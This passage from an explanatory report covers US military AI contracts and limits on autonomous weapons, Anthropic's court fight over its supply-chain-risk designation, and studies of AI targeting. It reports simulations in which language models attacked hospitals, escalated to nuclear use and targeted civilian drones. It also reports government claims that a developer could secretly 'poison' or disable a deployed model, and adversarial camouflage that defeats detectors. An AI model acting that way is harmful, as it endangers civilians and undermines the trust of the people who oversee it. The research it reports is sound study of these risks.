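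The server rule still keeps the contracted models out of drones that must fight without a connection, and on servers where OpenAI's classifiers can run. It doesn't cover OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models, which the Pentagon could put on a drone without the company's involvement.

### The terms Anthropic had, offered and refused

Anthropic began with a stricter contract and weaker technical controls. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of the company's model for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes an addendum to the company's usage policy that allowed government customers additional uses, such as analysing foreign intelligence. By January 2026 the terms also permitted offensive cyber operations, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions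 for Summary Judgment* (2026). They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

In some passages of its complaint, Anthropic adds the words "without human oversight" to the second prohibition. The prohibition might therefore have allowed a weapon with a human supervisor, depending on what the supervisor had to do. Unlike OpenAI's clause, it applied whether or not a law or policy required human control, so the Pentagon could not have removed it by rewriting Directive 3000.09.

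Anthropic had almost no means of enforcing this policy, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California described as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon or a contractor had deployed it. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the monitoring software could not intervene. thezvi gave a different account in March, writing, partly from private sources, that Anthropic's classifiers could refuse requests and that its engineers could monitor queries. The court's version is more credible, because the government had strong reason to dispute Anthropic's account in court and offered no evidence against it. Anthropic did have an interest in playing down its access, since it was defending itself against the charge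 that it might sabotage the model.

OpenAI's criticism that other laboratories relied mainly on usage policies is therefore fairly accurate for Anthropic. Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater" in a staff memo that leaked in early March.

In the fall of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, without usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed except for the same two uses, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Its exception for weapons seems to have become more flexible during the talks. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reports a disagreement about what would happen if missiles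 were flying towards the United States. People familiar with the administration said Amodei had told officials to check with Anthropic during such an attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said every draft it proposed had allowed its models to support missile defence.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, said in court that Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. The US District Court for the Northern District of California treated this as an offer to allow exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions. The court's reading is fair, but Michael had a practical point, because nobody can negotiate an exception while a missile is in flight. A standing exception for missile defence solves that problem, and the 2015 open letter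 and the 2018 pledge also excluded such systems.

Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's counteroffers largely because of the qualifying language in them. According to thezvi, Michael described a clause in which the department would "ensure appropriate human oversight" and keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought "as appropriate" would let the Pentagon avoid the restriction whenever it judged an override inappropriate. There can be a good reason to leave out an override, since an enemy might find a way to use it, but a clause that allows this can also permit a weapon that nobody can stop. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the final offer came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

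Weapons may not have been the last obstacle to a deal between Anthropic and the Pentagon. thezvi thinks the two sides had probably found acceptable wording on weapons, and reports that the Pentagon had offered to drop most uses of "as appropriate" but insisted on analysing bulk data about Americans. On 4 March, after the Pentagon had decided to exclude Anthropic from its supply chain, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". If that was accurate, the Pentagon may have been willing to give Anthropic a firmer limit on weapons than the one OpenAI published. The final drafts are not public, so nobody outside the talks can compare the two limits.

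### Google, xAI and the agreements of May 2026

Google confirmed its classified agreement on 28 April. The Next Web reports that it lets the Pentagon use the Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose". The Information published what it said was the wording on weapons, though Reuters, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, could not verify it. In that wording, the parties agree that the system is "not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons "(including target selection) without appropriate human oversight and control". The agreement also gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", and requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters if the government asks.

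Google's reported restriction is broader than OpenAI's. It mentions target selection, so it could apply to a decision-support system as well as to a drone, and it does not depend on what Pentagon policy requires. But it may not be binding. According to The Decoder, Bullock told The Information that "should not be used for" has no legal weight because it signals that a use is unwelcome without making it a breach. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center added that appropriate oversight does not have to involve a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire. Google's duty to adjust its filters also gives it less technical control than OpenAI, which says it decides on its own safeguards.

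Even less is known about xAI's terms. In mid-February, *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (Axios, 2026) cited a senior administration official as saying that one of the three other laboratories had already accepted "all lawful use". Days later, xAI was reported to have agreed to that standard for Grok on classified systems. The text of the agreement has not been made public, so xAI might have obtained some qualification, but neither side has mentioned one. Axios also reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were already available on the Pentagon's unclassified systems, with their ordinary safeguards lifted.

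On 1 May the Department of War announced agreements with eight companies. *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Nvidia, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Anthropic is not on the list. The companies are to provide AI on two grades of classified network for "lawful operational use", which is close to the standard Hegseth had demanded in January. The announcement doesn't give the terms of the agreements, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI and Google kept their earlier clauses.

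The announcement makes it harder to interpret Microsoft's and Amazon's published rules, which require some human oversight or control. If the agreements include those rules, the Pentagon has accepted limits of the kind it refused from Anthropic. The agreements may instead replace the rules, which would then not apply to the customer to which they are most relevant. Nvidia's position differs because it sells chips as well as models and has no comparable public rule on autonomous weapons.

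The table sets out what is known of each contract's limit on autonomous weapons.

| Company | Evidence for the terms | Limit on autonomous weapons | Lapses if technology improves? | Lapses if law or policy changes? | Lapses if a human supervises? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | Court papers | No lethal autonomous warfare | Not by its wording | No | Possibly, since Anthropic sometimes adds "without human oversight" |
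| OpenAI, February 2026 | Text published by the company | No independent direction of weapons where a rule requires human control | Not by its wording | No, according to OpenAI; yes, according to Howard and Versweyveld | Yes, if the model no longer acts independently |
| Google, April 2026 | Press reports of the wording | Weapons use, including target selection, is unwelcome without appropriate oversight and control | Not by its wording | Not by its wording | Yes, if the oversight and control are "appropriate" |
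| xAI, February 2026 | Press reports of the standard | None known | No known limit | No known limit | No known limit |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection, May 2026 | Pentagon announcement | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Amodei has publicly based Anthropic's limit on models not yet being reliable enough, but none of the known contract wording includes that condition. Even if Claude improved enough that this reason no longer applied, the limit would stay in the contract until the parties changed it.

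### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon's request for a model that seldom refuses appears in OpenAI's contract files. Biddle found it in a list of what OpenAI had to deliver, in a document marked as version P00003 of the company's prototype agreement. The list included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February, indicates that the company agreed to version P00003 that day.

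OpenAI denies that it accepted the phrase. Evans said the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, and that OpenAI had rejected the language and the department had removed it before signing. A Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". The government's lawyer had first told Biddle that the document was the signed version, but withdrew this within hours, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI. The lawyer later said the document was not final and that the correct one would follow.

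The Pentagon clearly wanted such a model, since OpenAI itself says the department proposed the language. Whether OpenAI ever agreed is less clear. Two texts with the same version number could easily exist during a negotiation, and releasing the signed one would quickly expose a false denial. But the reporters had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents they received is marked as a draft. Bliss's statement covers only active contracts, so an earlier one could have contained the phrase. The version of 27 February still has the heading on testing and refining Mission Models, but the government redacted everything under it.

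A low refusal rate isn't necessarily a cause for concern. Biddle reports that the consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, so a military that wants help with targeting needs a different version. Anthropic also made Claude Gov less likely to refuse requests about classified documents or military operations. The commercial version of Claude even refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The request is more awkward for OpenAI because it has promised to keep its technical safeguards and cites them as a reason to trust its red line. OpenAI may still be able to keep that promise if the model refuses orders to direct weapons without human control, but the disclosed pages don't list which requests the model should refuse.

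### What redacted contracts cannot show

OpenAI's redacted section on oversight might let the company inspect how the Pentagon uses its models, or it might only require the Pentagon to oversee itself. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received on Google and xAI, but this is weak evidence that those companies have none, because the government had not yet released their classified agreements. The government also redacted the descriptions of new deliverables in later versions of the prototype contracts. These deliverables could include work on drones or be limited to office software.

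The published wording also does not show who settles a disagreement. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if it thought a policy required human control over a particular weapon and the Pentagon disagreed, but it would first need to learn that its model was involved. The published wording does not require anyone to tell OpenAI this. It also does not define "autonomous weapons" or "human control". Definitions might be in an annex or might not exist. Commenting on the agreement, the University of Oxford noted that the full scope of OpenAI's safeguards remains uncertain while the contract is unpublished, and that the parties negotiated them quickly and without congressional oversight.

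In a letter to Hegseth on 6 July, Warren (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote that the Pentagon had disclosed only that the contracts permit lawful operational use. She requested the full terms for all eight companies by 20 July, including any limits on lethal autonomous weapons. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower language than it offered Anthropic, how xAI's February and May terms differed, and whether OpenAI's wording had changed since 28 February.

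## What the court case over Anthropic's limits shows

Outsiders know more about Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon than about its competitors' because Anthropic sued. In response, government lawyers publicly filed emails in which Dario Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged draft contract language, the memo that justified cutting the company off, and Michael's sworn statements. The judges had to decide whether the Pentagon could lawfully declare a supplier a danger to national security after the supplier refused a contract term. One court has ruled for Anthropic and another for the Pentagon.

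### The designation and its reach

President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth announced the measures on social media before anyone had completed the legal steps. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology on the afternoon of 27 February 2026. Just over an hour later, Hegseth wrote that no company doing business with the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". On 4 March Anthropic received a letter formally designating it a supply chain risk.

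The letter cited section 3252, which Congress passed because it worried that global supply chains exposed military computers to attack. The section lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier to reduce the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Such systems include those used for intelligence, for commanding forces and in weapons. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* reports that nobody had used the label this way against an American company before.

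Hegseth also made a determination under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic had to go to two courts because the determinations were made under separate laws, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains.

The formal designation covers much less than Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter affected customers only when they used Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract. On that reading, an arms manufacturer could not use Claude to write software for a missile it was building for the Pentagon, but could still use it for payroll. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity, though he never withdrew it.

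On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks, and told them to add the ban on them to current and future contracts with defence companies.

### Two courts, opposite rulings

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, three judges |
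| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: Lin blocks the designation and both social media orders | 8 April: judges leave the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Position in early December | Designation unlawful | Designation in force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

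In March, Lin restored the situation that existed before Trump's post but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by ordinary means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. The two sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

The Washington judges were more sympathetic to the government. In their April order, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, as quoted in Clearinghouse's case database entry, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

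Lin's August ruling went well beyond her first. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it publicly, and had denied the company due process by giving it no notice or chance to respond. In her view, section 3252 deals with covert acts such as hacking, so it does not cover a company that openly insists on a contract term. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its records contained no discussion of less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although the rules assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence. Anthropic lost on some points, including its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

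A month later Katsas and Rao upheld the other designation, holding that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk covered by the 2018 act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The different statutes explain only part of the conflict with Lin's ruling, because the majority also found that Hegseth had acted constitutionally.

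On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of "hostility or bad motive". *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words show which threats Congress had in mind. The court had not responded by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse bases this prediction on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed pro-government rulings. There was no public sign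 of a decision by early December.

### What the evidence says about weapons

The US District Court for the Northern District of California describes no evidence that Anthropic's limit had delayed any specific weapon or operation. The ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" had applied throughout the Pentagon's use of Claude. During that time, the department's security agency cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and the company says that, outside the contract talks, it heard only praise for Claude's performance.

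Michael swore that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. This is the closest thing in the case to a blocked operation, but Michael did not claim that Anthropic had tried to stop anything. The Pentagon's records don't show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or objected on moral or legal grounds. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

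Hegseth seems to have found the limit reasonable, at least in private. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, said under oath that at the 24 February meeting where he issued his ultimatum, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. The government did not dispute her account. Four days after the meeting, OpenAI published its own red line on autonomous weapons. OpenAI may not yet have raised the matter with the Pentagon, or Hegseth may have been exaggerating to put pressure on Amodei.

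Anthropic's filings support the view that its limit is conditional, but some of their language sounds more permanent. In the emails, Amodei wrote that the proposed guardrails came from knowing how "these particular models behave", including how they fail, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise. In a sworn statement, the company said that giving up its limits would "contradict our deeply held values". The two statements are compatible if the value is refusing to sell a model for a task it cannot do safely.

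The government's fears were mostly about Anthropic's control over Claude, not about autonomous weapons. In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed a red line. He also argued that terms stricter than the law gave the company an "operational veto", and that this alone met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. If he were right, any supplier that insisted on a binding limit on autonomous weapons could qualify as a supply chain risk.

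The warning that Anthropic might interfere during an operation did not hold up in the lawsuit, because Anthropic has no access to deployed models. Michael repeated the warning in a declaration on 17 March but dropped it from his next one, a week later. The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude by secretly training its own moral judgments into it. Lin replied that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before deploying it, and that other suppliers could also hide unwanted functions in their updates.

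The revised argument has some merit, because developers do shape how their models respond to requests about weapons, and testers could miss a behaviour that appears only in rare situations. But the same concern applies to every company that trains models for the Pentagon, and accepting "any lawful use" would not remove it. Government lawyers wrote that the risk existed "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", which weakens the claim that the dispute was about Anthropic's refusal to sign.

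### Who filed briefs and what they reveal

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists fifteen outside briefs supporting Anthropic and one supporting the Pentagon, from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute. Anthropic's supporters include civil liberties groups, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, investors, former defense secretary Leon Panetta, and a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers. The coalition is broad, but its members need not oppose autonomous weapons. A retired general could want the armed forces to have them and still think the Pentagon should not label an American company an adversary for refusing to supply them.

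No major AI developer appears on that list under its own name. Microsoft's brief for Anthropic is not among the fifteen, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed "in their personal capacities", so their brief does not commit their employers to a position. OpenAI had publicly opposed the designation, but both it and Google had Pentagon contracts to protect, and opposing a customer in court is a bigger step than criticising its decision.

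In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand how the technology could cause catastrophe. They were defending the right to argue for limits. In the passages Lin quotes, they do not say which limits they would choose themselves.

Trade groups objected on more commercial grounds. Associations of government contractors told Lin of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray" and said their members might have to rebuild products containing Anthropic's technology. TechNet and three other technology associations, filing as Industry Trade Associations (2026), also supported Anthropic in Washington.

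### What the judges did not decide

Neither case required a ruling on whether autonomous weapons are lawful. Anthropic argued that the government had violated the company's rights, exceeded its own powers and ignored procedure, and none of these claims depends on what the law of war allows. Lin's ruling lets the Pentagon end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully, and she wrote that it is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". She did not hold that the armed forces must accept a supplier's limits.

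Lin's protection for Anthropic depends heavily on the company having spoken out. The government claimed it would have made the same designation if Anthropic had refused the terms silently, but Lin found that it had not proved this. Under her reasoning, a company that quietly rejected a clause on autonomous weapons and then lost its contract would have a much weaker case. Parloff (2026), who followed the July hearing live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, reports that Lin asked whether the government could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

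The courts also did not have to decide whether the government can force a company to drop its limits. At the February meeting, Hegseth had threatened to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. He chose the designation instead. Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, because using the Act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger to national security.

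For other developers, the Washington ruling matters more while it stands. A company that insists on a limit risks losing its own Pentagon contract, and the Pentagon may be able to stop other contractors from using that company's models in military work. Anthropic made a similar point in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

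### Where Claude was removed and where it stayed

Civilian agencies acted within hours or days of Trump's order. The US District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP", and the agency in charge of nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. The March injunction barred agencies from carrying out the order, and in April news outlets reported that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy Mythos, Anthropic's new model. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, which was telling a court at the time that Anthropic was a threat. NASA had ended at least some of its access to Anthropic's products only weeks before.

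Private companies were also unsure what they could do. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for non-military work on a Food and Drug Administration contract. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Lin's injunction suspended Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, but the September ruling revived the uncertainty for defence contractors. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

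The Pentagon did not finish replacing Claude within the planned 180 days, which ended at the start of September. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, quotes Michael as saying on 10 September that the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and would move the rest by the end of the month. The department had moved the work on Maven, its targeting system, months earlier.

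As that work moved to other suppliers, it was no longer covered by the firmest known contractual limit on autonomous weapons. The new suppliers work under the May agreements, whose terms are mostly secret. Michael said in September that the Pentagon needs to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way", which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that its contract contains red lines.

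## Tests of whether AI models can be trusted to select targets

Suppose a weapon scans 10,000 objects, of which 100 are lawful targets. Its software correctly classifies 99 percent of the targets and 99 percent of the other objects. It therefore flags 99 of the 100 targets, but also 99 of the other 9,900 objects. If the weapon attacks everything it flags, half its strikes are on objects that are not lawful targets.

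The rarity of the targets matters as much as the accuracy of the software. In the table, accuracy stays at 99 percent and only the number of targets changes.

| Lawful targets among 10,000 objects | Targets flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 90 | 8% |
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 100 | 91% |

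In general, the share of strikes that are wrong is f(1 − p) / [hp + f(1 − p)], where p is the share of objects that are targets, h is the share of targets the software flags, and f is the share of other objects it flags by mistake. With 100 targets, to keep wrong strikes to one in a hundred, the software could raise only one false alarm among the 9,900 other objects, about a hundredth as many as before. A commander could also reduce the share of wrong strikes by sending the weapon somewhere with few other objects. A Phalanx gun guarding a ship on the open sea is closer to the top row of the table, and a drone over a city is closer to the bottom.

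Requiring a second sensor to agree before each strike greatly reduces mistaken strikes if its errors are independent of the first's. If the second sensor were also 99 percent accurate, the weapon would hit about 98 targets and one other object. But two cameras may well misidentify the same objects.

Dario Amodei has justified Anthropic's limit partly by saying that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He published no test results with that claim, but researchers elsewhere have tested parts of it.

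### Recognising the right object

Vision software often does worse on objects that look different from those in its training images. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 kinds of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. They scored it from 0 to 100 on how accurately it both labelled and located vehicles. It scored 86.6 on ordinary photographs but 56.8 on 303 photographs of vehicles under branches, netting or other camouflage.

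Most of the camouflaged vehicles were close to the camera and still easy to see, so the main difficulty was telling one type from another. The types included the Russian T-90 tank and the German Leopard 2, and an army that confused those two could attack its own side. The researchers used an image-editing model to add camouflage to the training photographs, which raised the score to 69.9 without lowering it on ordinary photographs. This recovered less than half of the drop in score, and the method depended on knowing which kinds of camouflage to expect. The test covered one detector and a small set of images.

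An enemy can also design a camouflage pattern to defeat a particular detector. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports simulations in which one such pattern cut an older detector's average score on a vehicle from 90 to 53. When the vehicle was viewed from 45 degrees above, as a drone might see it, the score fell from 85 to 11. The simulations assumed that the attacker knew the detector's internal workings. An enemy might learn these from a captured drone, since even the Russian wreckage in Ukraine contained unencrypted files.

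Camouflage mostly causes military vehicles to be missed or mislabelled. Mistaking a civilian object for a target is a more serious error. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (Acharya, Goyette and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which language models directed four defending drones and could make this error. Three small models that can read images, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, played 80 games each. Each approaching object had a 70 percent chance of being a hostile drone, a 15 percent chance of being a bird and a 15 percent chance of being a civilian drone. The model saw a picture of each object and decided whether to send a drone against it.

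The models sent a drone after a bird at most once in 240 games. They went after civilian drones far more often, and Gemini did so 134 times. By the game's odds, only about 30 civilian drones would have appeared in Gemini's games, so the count must include repeated orders against the same drone. The researchers deliberately kept the simulation crude, with a fixed picture that did not change with distance or viewing angle. Even so, it was useful to count birds and civilian drones separately, because a single accuracy figure would not have shown that nearly all the mistakes involved the civilian objects that most resembled targets. The game was also much easier than a search for 100 targets among 10,000 objects, because hostile drones were the majority.

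### Choosing what to attack

A model can recognise objects correctly and still choose the wrong target. Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that language models tended to escalate simulated conflicts. For *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapted their code to study targeting. In each of the 90 simulations, one model (GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 or LLaMA-3.1) played six countries over 14 turns. On each turn, a country could take up to three actions from a menu of 30. Five of the 30 were attacks on civilian sites, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. These sites were plainly labelled, so the models did not have to recognise them.

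LLaMA-3.1 attacked at least one civilian site in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in about a sixth. The models also chose more harmful strikes as a crisis went on. Expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 per strike in the early turns to 27.7 in the last ones, counting strikes on civilian sites and on infrastructure with both civilian and military uses.

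Drinkall acknowledges that the menu of actions may have encouraged aggression, since half of them were strikes, and there were no human players for comparison. Attacks on civilian sites were also a small share of the models' actions. LLaMA-3.1 averaged about 3.5 per simulation out of as many as 252 actions, or around 1.4 percent. Over a long campaign, however, a rate like that makes an unlawful attack close to certain.

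*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US military documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and ethics. GPT-4o tied for first place with 95.4 percent. The same model attacked civilian sites in a third of Drinkall's simulations, so ignorance of the law does not seem to explain those attacks, and a high score on the rules is weak evidence that a model will follow them in a crisis.

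Model size also matters. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios from wars since 1945. The leading closed models mostly stayed within the law, but small models built for edge deployment broke it at rates approaching 70 percent. Compressing a model to fit on limited hardware made its decisions much worse, as did withholding information, while having it reason explicitly before answering helped. The models with the best legal judgment need a server and a working link, so a drone that has to operate through jamming would have to carry one of the small models that did worst.

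Amodei also complained of a "basic unpredictability" in AI models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured something similar by asking eight models the same questions about nuclear policy five times each. On questions about whether to escalate a crisis, all five answers matched only 43 percent of the time on average, and 47 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For about a quarter of these questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others.

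The researchers used a setting that allows random variation and shuffled the order of the options each time, so an operator could probably get steadier answers. But steadier answers are not necessarily safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent of the eight models on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 percent of its answers. The language of the prompt also affects the answers, though it should be irrelevant. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), models showed more restraint when they worked in French or Japanese than in English.

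How researchers set up a test can change the result even more. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 in 86 percent. Yet when Jensen and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, all of them chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of their answers.

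The length of the games explains part of the gap. They averaged about 16 turns, and a 2 percent chance on each turn adds up to more than one in four over a whole game. The rest probably comes from playing against an opponent, often with a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a time limit and in every game with one. A nuclear crisis is very different from picking out vehicles in a valley, but attacks have deadlines too, and GPT-5.2 would have seemed fairly restrained in a test without them.

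### Whether a person catches the mistake

If a person reviews each recommendation, the software can make more mistakes without causing wrong strikes, provided that the person notices them. Many critics of military AI expect people to defer to the machine, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested this on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education. (Horowitz worked on the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive.)

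Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They gave an answer, received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could then change it. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it 8.3 percent of the time and the civilians 18.2 percent, after adjustment for differences such as sex and practice scores. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested.

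If reviewers wrongly approved the same shares of the 99 false alarms in the opening example, cadets would let through about 8 wrong strikes and civilians about 18. Both figures are far below 99, but the experiment favoured the human reviewers in two ways. Participants formed their own opinion before they saw the advice, whereas an officer working through a list of targets usually sees the software's recommendation first. The comparison also used only the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to check the answer, but in war a second opinion is most valuable when the picture is inconclusive.

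Other research is similarly mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in the task. When experts did something close to their real work, the evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent. People therefore don't always accept what a machine tells them, though tired officers with hundreds of targets to approve may behave like the online participants.

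*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) raises a different problem, which better training would not solve. It argues that when AI agents built on language models take over parts of the kill chain, the same features that make the agents useful leave human judgment there with too little effect to do what people expect of it. The cadets could compare an aircraft with a printed guide, but an officer who receives a model's summary of a thousand intelligence reports can check it only by reading the reports.

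### The case that machines would err less

Error rates mean little without a human error rate for comparison. The West Point cadets got nearly a quarter of the aircraft wrong in practice rounds, with no time limit. They were new to the task, but experienced crews also make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down a civilian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

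Supporters of autonomous weapons argue from cases like this that machines could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Software does not panic, tire or want revenge. A drone can also wait for a better view, since holding fire risks only the drone. If a person has a few seconds to approve each strike and sees only what the software displays, their approval may add little except delay and the occasional error like the one on the Vincennes.

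The argument is strongest for weapons with a narrow task. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) points out that some anti-ship missiles can already select particular ships within a group, and that "last mile" autonomy mostly raises questions about reliability, predictability and targeting mistakes. Engineers can measure these for a missile that looks for one class of warship at sea. Measuring them is much harder for a general-purpose model that has to decide whether a van near a front line is carrying soldiers or a family.

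A thousand drones with the same software will probably misread the same object in the same way until somebody finds and corrects the fault, whereas a thousand soldiers will make many different mistakes and may notice one another's. Drones could therefore do more damage than soldiers in a single day, even if they make mistakes less often.

A fair comparison would give soldiers and software the same task with the same information. Neither Drinkall nor Jensen and colleagues had human participants. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. Those models are old, and the study was about strategy, so it does not settle whether a current model would pick out vehicles better than a tired gunner.

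### What result would be good enough

None of these experiments took place in combat, and none combined recognition, choice and human review in a single attack. Most also used commercial versions of models that their developers have since surpassed, and those versions may behave differently from the ones armed forces use. Military testers could run better tests, and the Pentagon's directive requires them to test realistically, but most of their results are secret.

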